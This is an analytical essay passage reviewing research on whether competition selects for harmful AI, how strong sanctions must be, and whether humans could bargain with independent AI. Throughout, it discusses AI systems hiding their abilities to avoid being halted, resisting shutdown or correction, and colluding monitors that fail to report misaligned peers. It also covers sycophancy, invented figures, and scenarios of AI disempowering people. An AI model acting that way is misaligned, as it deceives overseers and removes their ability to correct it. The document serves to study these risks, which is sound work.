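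One objection is that a capable system could work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, when the argument was supposed to explain how it became selfish. This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but it offers little reassurance about deception, because a system could acquire a harmful objective in another way, such as by being trained on the wrong measure.

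Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies may want AI systems that kill efficiently. Breeders can get traits they didn't choose, and Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". El and Zou fully controlled which versions of their models survived, but because they selected for popularity, they got more invented figures in some runs. These false claims would help the seller or candidate using the model at the expense of customers or voters. The experiment therefore supports the claim that competition can select for harmful conduct, but not that it makes AI systems selfish.

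The two sides agree more about sycophancy. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy, because a system can spread by merely appearing useful. A bank might keep buying a system that told its managers what they wanted to hear, even if the system had no desire for power.

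The debate continued in 2026 after the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI". Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes their distinction between *breeder scenarios*, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close ecosystem scenarios are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control.

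People still decide which leading models to release, which supports Boudry's view of the present. But AI systems now do a growing share of the work of developing their successors, as Anthropic's estimates for Claude suggest. Human control over their reproduction could therefore weaken gradually, without any system escaping. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require such controls.

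### How strong must sanctions be?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) expresses part of this dispute mathematically, within a larger model of bargaining between people and AI. Suppose an aligned variant of an AI system leaves people a share *x* of the resources it handles and keeps 1 − *x*. A misaligned variant leaves people nothing, but monitors detect it with probability *q* and then take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, so it keeps 1 − *σq* on average.

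If each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, misaligned variants spread if and only if 1 − *σq* is greater than 1 − *x*, which simplifies to

*σq* < *x*

In other words, they spread if the expected sanction is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up. With *x* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.4:

| Chance of detection (*q*) | Expected sanction (*σq*) | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variants |
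|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Spread |
| 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Neither spread nor shrink |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Die out |

Even a small advantage adds up. If the size of each generation is proportional to the resources the last one kept, misaligned variants in the first row grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 71 generations. Better detection can't always prevent this, because if the sanction were only 20% of a variant's resources, misaligned variants would spread even if monitors caught every one.

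Less extreme misalignment is easier to deter but probably harder to notice. An expected sanction of 6.25% would cancel the advantage of a variant that left people 20% instead of 25%. But monitors might not be able to tell such a small shortfall from an honest variant's bad month.

The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned systems. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population and *q*₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned, the chance of detection becomes *q*₀(1 − *z*). Setting the expected sanction equal to *x* gives a tipping point:

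*z*† = 1 − *x*/(*σq*₀)

With *x* = 0.25, *σ* = 0.5 and *q*₀ = 0.8, the tipping point is 1 − 0.25/0.4 = 37.5%.

| Misaligned share of population | Chance of detection | Expected sanction | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.32 | Misaligned variants die out |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.25 | The shares stay the same |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Misaligned variants take over |

A population could cross this point suddenly if, for example, 40% of agents ran on one company's model and a faulty update made them all misaligned. The remaining monitors would be too few to reverse the change. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

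In this model, a sanction is any loss imposed on a misaligned variant, including a developer retiring it or customers leaving. In these terms, Boudry and Friederich argue that developers and customers keep *σq* above *x*, while Hendrycks expects competition to push it below *x*. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real market, so the condition can't settle which of them is right. The condition also assumes that variants that keep more resources spread faster, which may not be true while developers choose models for other reasons.

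### When competition rewards good conduct

Competition can make honest systems more successful if buyers can observe how they behave, and a minority of careful buyers can be enough to protect the rest. In the sales pitch example, suppose a fraction *c* of buyers check the claims and always choose the honest pitch. The others still choose the false pitch 60% of the time, so its overall chance of winning is 0.6(1 − *c*), which is below one half if more than one buyer in six checks. If the false pitch persuaded 75% of the buyers who didn't check, more than one buyer in three would have to check.

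Most of the evidence for this effect comes from other industries. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete partly on their safety records, and that flying became much safer while they competed. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety. Regulation and liability played a large part in both industries, so these cases do not show that competition for customers would have been enough on its own.

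AI systems are harder to judge than aircraft. A plane crash is public and investigators can usually find its cause, whereas a reader may never learn that an AI system invented a figure. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has many more uses than nuclear power, and that engineers understand how it works less well. They predict that institutions will respond with testing and regulation that cover these uses, but current controls are uneven. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training a model on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

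The evidence on the other side is more direct because it comes from AI systems, but most of it is from simulations in which the audience could not check the claims they were given. El and Zou note that real users might know enough to punish false claims. Giving half of the simulated customers the original product descriptions would test this.

Even well-informed buyers have little reason to reject an AI system because it harms other people. A campaign may be happy with a model that wins votes by inventing figures, and a company may keep an agent that misleads its suppliers. Governments can face similar incentives. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a contest between the United States and China to develop human-level AI first could become a race to the bottom on safety practices.

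The bank will eventually notice if its loan-scoring system approves too many bad loans, and can then switch to another vendor. Competition therefore gives vendors much more reason to protect the bank's money than to protect the savings of the importer's sister, who has no say in which system the bank buys.

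## Could humans and AI systems with different objectives strike a lasting bargain?

The importer's sister can't influence the vendor because she has nothing it needs and no easy way to penalize it. Parties that can offer or withhold something can bargain even when their objectives are opposed. Some researchers have asked whether people could bargain this way with future AI systems that pursue their own goals over long periods and can resist shutdown. If so, people might be safe even if developers never got the systems' objectives right.

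### Why parties fight when a deal would suit both

Fighting wastes resources, so there is usually a peaceful division that both sides would prefer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a conflict that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% of the original resources from fighting (0.5 × 80%), so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40%.

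In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and may gain by misrepresenting it. In the example, suppose the AI side knows that it would win 80% of the time, but humans still believe the odds are even. The AI side then expects 64% from fighting and humans expect 40%, so no division can give both sides what they expect. The AI side could announce its strength, but a weak AI would have reason to make the same announcement.

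The other reason is that one side may be unable to make a believable promise. Suppose the AI side has a 20% chance of winning a fight today but will have a 90% chance next year. If they fight today, humans can expect 64% and the AI side 16%, so both would do better with a permanent 70–30 split in favour of humans. But next year the AI side could expect 72% from fighting and would have reason to demand at least that much, leaving humans with at most 28%. If humans foresee this, and one year matters little compared with all the years after it, they do better to fight now.

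In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or interpret how they work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. AI systems may also gain power in sudden jumps, which makes promises about the future harder to believe. Rendall and colleagues, writing about rivalry between states, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They also suggest that advanced AI could help states monitor agreements and make binding commitments. Such monitoring would be less reassuring if the AI system doing it were a party to the agreement.

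A safety policy can also give AI systems a reason to hide information. Mohseni considers a policy of halting any system that proves highly capable. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to such a system and tests catch 30% of systems that hide their abilities. Hiding is then worth 7 on average, so a capable system will hide its abilities if it loses less than 7 by hiding them. Mohseni proves that this holds for well-aligned systems too, provided highly capable systems are rare enough that people let apparently weak ones continue. Concealment would therefore not be evidence of bad intentions. Researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on tests, but this doesn't show that a model would do so to avoid a halt.

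### Turning one contest into many trades

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is its owner's property, and a company whose system shares 40% of its goals has every reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The old system then has a reason to resist. In their model, each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack by humans. Humans' payoff comes first:

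| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce a different game, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down would not reliably help. Suppose humans keep control of an AI system and take the full 5,000 from a one-sided attack, but give some of it back to respect this right. The system will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from mutual conflict. Humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 therefore works. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead,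 no transfer would work, because it would have to be above 1,000 and below 999. Humans also give something up by respecting the right, so AI systems might expect them to withdraw it later.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them. Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time that the system can use for its own goals. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack:

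| | AI attacks | AI keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans keep trading** | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Peace is now possible but not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. Let *W* be the total value of trade to each side, and *q* the probability that the other side will trade. Trading yields *qW* on average and attacking yields 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better only if

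*q* > 1,000 / (*W* − 4,000)

Each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will trade if *W* is 5,001, but only 17% sure if *W* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, and suggest granting AI systems rights before they become dangerous, to signal that humans intend to trade.

They don't discount later trades, and write that doing so would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If the relationship has a 0.1% chance of ending after each trade, the total is at most 3,000. The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 however much it has already earned. If the attacker could keep its earnings, only future trades would deter it.

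The proposal therefore depends on AI systems continuing to need something from people. Salib and Goldstein make an exception for "high-power" systems, which could defeat humanity with almost no loss or risk to themselves, or have nothing to gain from trade. Rights would not restrain such systems. Rights could also help a weaker system gather the resources to become high-power, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and would not grant them rights to privacy or reproduction.

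Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. But this evidence comes from groups with broadly similar abilities, so it is a weak guide to what happens when one side no longer needs the other.

### When a peaceful bargain leaves people worse off

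Mohseni compares how humans would fare under a peaceful bargain with how well off they were before AI (the *pre-AI baseline*), instead of with how they would fare in a war. Bargaining guarantees humans only what they would have without a deal, called their disagreement point. This may be lower than the baseline, for example because AI systems could outbid people for land and energy.

In the model, humans get a share *x* of all resources and the AI side gets the rest. The humans' payoff is

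*u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* was 1 and humans had everything, so the baseline is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 0.63. Suppose technology developed with AI raises *s* to 4. Humans then need a share of only 0.25 to be as well off as before, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

The AI's *independence*, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. Its capability, *κ*, is how much it can produce from all the resources at full productivity. If it took everything and worked alone, it would produce *κθ*. If it gave humans a share *x* in return for their help, it would produce *κ*(1 − *x*). An AI that cares only about its own output gains from the exchange only if

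*κ*(1 − *x*) > *κθ*, or *x* < 1 − *θ*

Since humans need at least 0.25, both sides can gain from exchange only while *θ* is below 0.75. This assumes that sustaining human labour and institutions takes no more than a quarter of all resources. Capability cancels out, so a more capable AI is no less willing to trade unless it is also more independent.

| Independence (*θ*) | Largest share the AI would give | Humans' payoff compared with the baseline |
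|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 137% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 52% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Humans may get less than these limits. Suppose a failed negotiation would leave them with half of their pre-AI payoff. An AI with all the bargaining power could then offer them only that half, even if it depended on them completely.

Humans would have a second source of leverage if they could make the AI worse off when the two sides fail to agree. Salib and Goldstein suggest, for example, an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips. If the AI would lose a fraction *γ* of its full output without a deal, the largest share it would give humans rises to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. A fully independent AI would then leave humans above their baseline only if *γ* were more than 0.25. But a loss of 100 units is half the output of an AI with a capability of 200 and only a tenth of the output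 of one with a capability of 1,000, so the threatened loss would have to grow with the AI's capability.

### How much would an independent AI have to care?

A fully independent AI might still give people resources because it cared about their welfare. Mohseni measures this with *alignment*, *α*, which runs from 0 to 1. The AI gives a weight of *α* to the humans' payoff and 1 − *α* to its own output. Giving humans a share *x* costs it *κx* in output, so it is better off than if it gave them nothing only if

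*αu*(*x*) > (1 − *α*)*κx*

Each extra unit of resources helps humans less than the last, so a share above 0.25 gives the AI no better a ratio of benefit to cost. Setting *x* to 0.25 and *u* to 0.63 therefore gives the minimum alignment at which humans can stay above their baseline:

*α* ≥ 0.25*κ* / (0.25*κ* + 0.63)

This minimum applies however the two sides divide the gains. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it gives humans a share above 0.25 only if its objective still favors giving them more at 0.25. The requirement then becomes *κ*/(*κ* + 1.47), where 1.47 is the rate at which humans gain from additional resources at that share.

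| Capability (*κ*) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These numbers depend on the units used for the two payoffs, so 0.98 doesn't mean that an AI must be "98% aligned" in any absolute sense. But for any fixed units, the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, if humans' needs stay the same.

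### Stopping while it is still possible

Mohseni also applies the problem of believable promises to AI development. Humans reach a first agreement with an AI, then choose whether to halt its development or let it become more capable and bargain again. In one computed example, capability rises from 2 to 100. Mohseni calculated the result for 1,681 combinations of later independence and bargaining power. The table shows how often humans halt even though some later division would have been better for both sides:

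| Alignment (*α*) | Combinations with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

Moderate alignment makes the problem worse because the AI offers humans a better first agreement, so they have more to lose by continuing. If the AI could bind itself to a later division, wasteful halts would not occur. But someone would have to enforce that promise after the AI had become far more capable. Mohseni adds that the terms of such a promise would reflect each side's bargaining power when they made it, so humans should seek one while they still have leverage.

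### What is proved and what is assumed

Mohseni's theorems assume, rather than prove, that AI systems will become independent and hard to threaten. The claim about near-perfect alignment also assumes *insatiable goals*, meaning that as an AI becomes more capable, the value it places on extra resources keeps growing relative to the value humans place on them.

| Claim | Status | Evidence from present systems |
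|---|---|---|
| Without alignment, humans stay above their baseline only if they have enough leverage | Theorem | Nobody has measured independence or the share humans need |
| Independence grows with capability | Assumption | AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but people still run the supply chains for chips and power |
| The costs humans can impose shrink relative to what AI can produce | Assumption | Developers routinely retire models, which is not a test against a system able to resist |
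| AI goals are insatiable | Assumption | No direct test |
| The alignment required approaches 1 | Theorem, if goals are insatiable and AI is fully independent | None |

The numbers depend most on the assumption about goals. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings, once with the value of the AI's goal growing with capability and once without. An alignment of at least 0.9 was necessary in about 42% of combinations when the value grew and in none when it did not. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the settings, so they are not probabilities. The required alignment also stops rising if technology makes resources more productive for humans as fast as AI becomes more capable. If *s* always equals *κ*, an alignment of about 0.73 is enough, however capable the AI becomes. Humans probably cannot keep pace forever, because they need some land, food and energy.

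AI systems could plausibly come to depend less on people for work done on computers, but this is less certain for the whole economy. There, an AI would have to replace human work throughout the supply chain, including building and maintaining the machines it runs on. Mohseni acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might never stop depending on people.

At present, neither humans nor AI systems act as a single party. In the traffic experiments, copies of the same model crowded onto one road, although they would all have gained by spreading out. Competition among AI systems helps people only up to a point, because no system will bid more for human help than that help is worth to it. With *θ* at 0.9, humans can't get more than 10%, however many systems compete. If several AI systems care about people, each would prefer the others to provide for them, and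 less caring variants may spread unless sanctions stop them.

Dividing humanity into groups makes the result less favourable for most people. If an AI can buy the same input from several similar groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls the computing that AI depends on. The elite needs no alignment until independence reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they were as well placed as the elite, they would need no alignment at 0.5.

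### Would people always have something to sell?

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even if AI systems became better at every task. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges only $300, so hiring one saves her $200. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might prefer to let them starve.

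Mohseni replies, convincingly, that comparative advantage guarantees only that human work adds something, which may be less than the resources people need are worth. Suppose human labour adds 10 to an AI's output, but the resources people use would add 25 if the AI took them. Trading is better for the AI than ignoring people, but taking their resources is better still if it can do so easily. The law stops the lawyer from seizing the accountant's house. Working animals had no such protection, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Comparative advantage may delay people's loss of leverage for a long time, but it can't rule it out.

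### Would people be cheap to keep?

Another objection is that a very rich AI could easily keep people comfortable. Mohseni attributes a version of this to Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI with a bounded goal would have little reason to harm people who cared only about consumption. If it could get everything it wanted without taking what people have, they would keep their baseline even without a bargain.

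But people may also want to be able to correct an AI, and it may resist correction even if its goal is bounded. Let *c* be the weight people place on this control, *ρ* the chance that they would use it to correct the AI, and *g* how fully the AI achieves its goal, from 0 to 1. If the AI has all the bargaining power, and no gain in consumption would make up for losing all control, people stay above their baseline only if

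*α* ≥ *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, *g* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.67. If people were certain to correct it, the requirement would rise to 0.80, because it would lose more by accepting their control. Unlike the earlier requirement, this one doesn't approach 1 as capability grows.

Barnett's objection is strongest as an argument that a little alignment could be enough to protect people. If people needed only 1% of resources and the AI's capability stayed at 1, an alignment of about 0.03 would keep them above their baseline, even if the AI had all the bargaining power. But a fully independent AI with no alignment gives up some of its output whenever it leaves people anything it could use. It has no reason to accept even a small loss unless people can ensure that it would lose more by taking their resources.

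### Could laws outlast people's leverage?

Institutions might protect people even after AI systems stopped needing them. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni discusses, argues that what matters most is a law all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. Mohseni answers that somebody has to enforce that law. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the law works as a constraint built into the AI, it is a form of alignment.

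This reply leaves out a reason AI systems might uphold the law even if they don't care about people. If many AI systems traded with one another, each would want its own property to be safe, and if human property were seized, every owner might worry about being next. Most of Mohseni's results treat AI as a single party, so they don't cover this possibility. But AI systems could also agree on laws that protected only one another.

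Salib and Goldstein cite a historical case that supports both possibilities. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. The seizures therefore hurt trade well beyond the targeted group, but the Inquisition continued them despite the damage.
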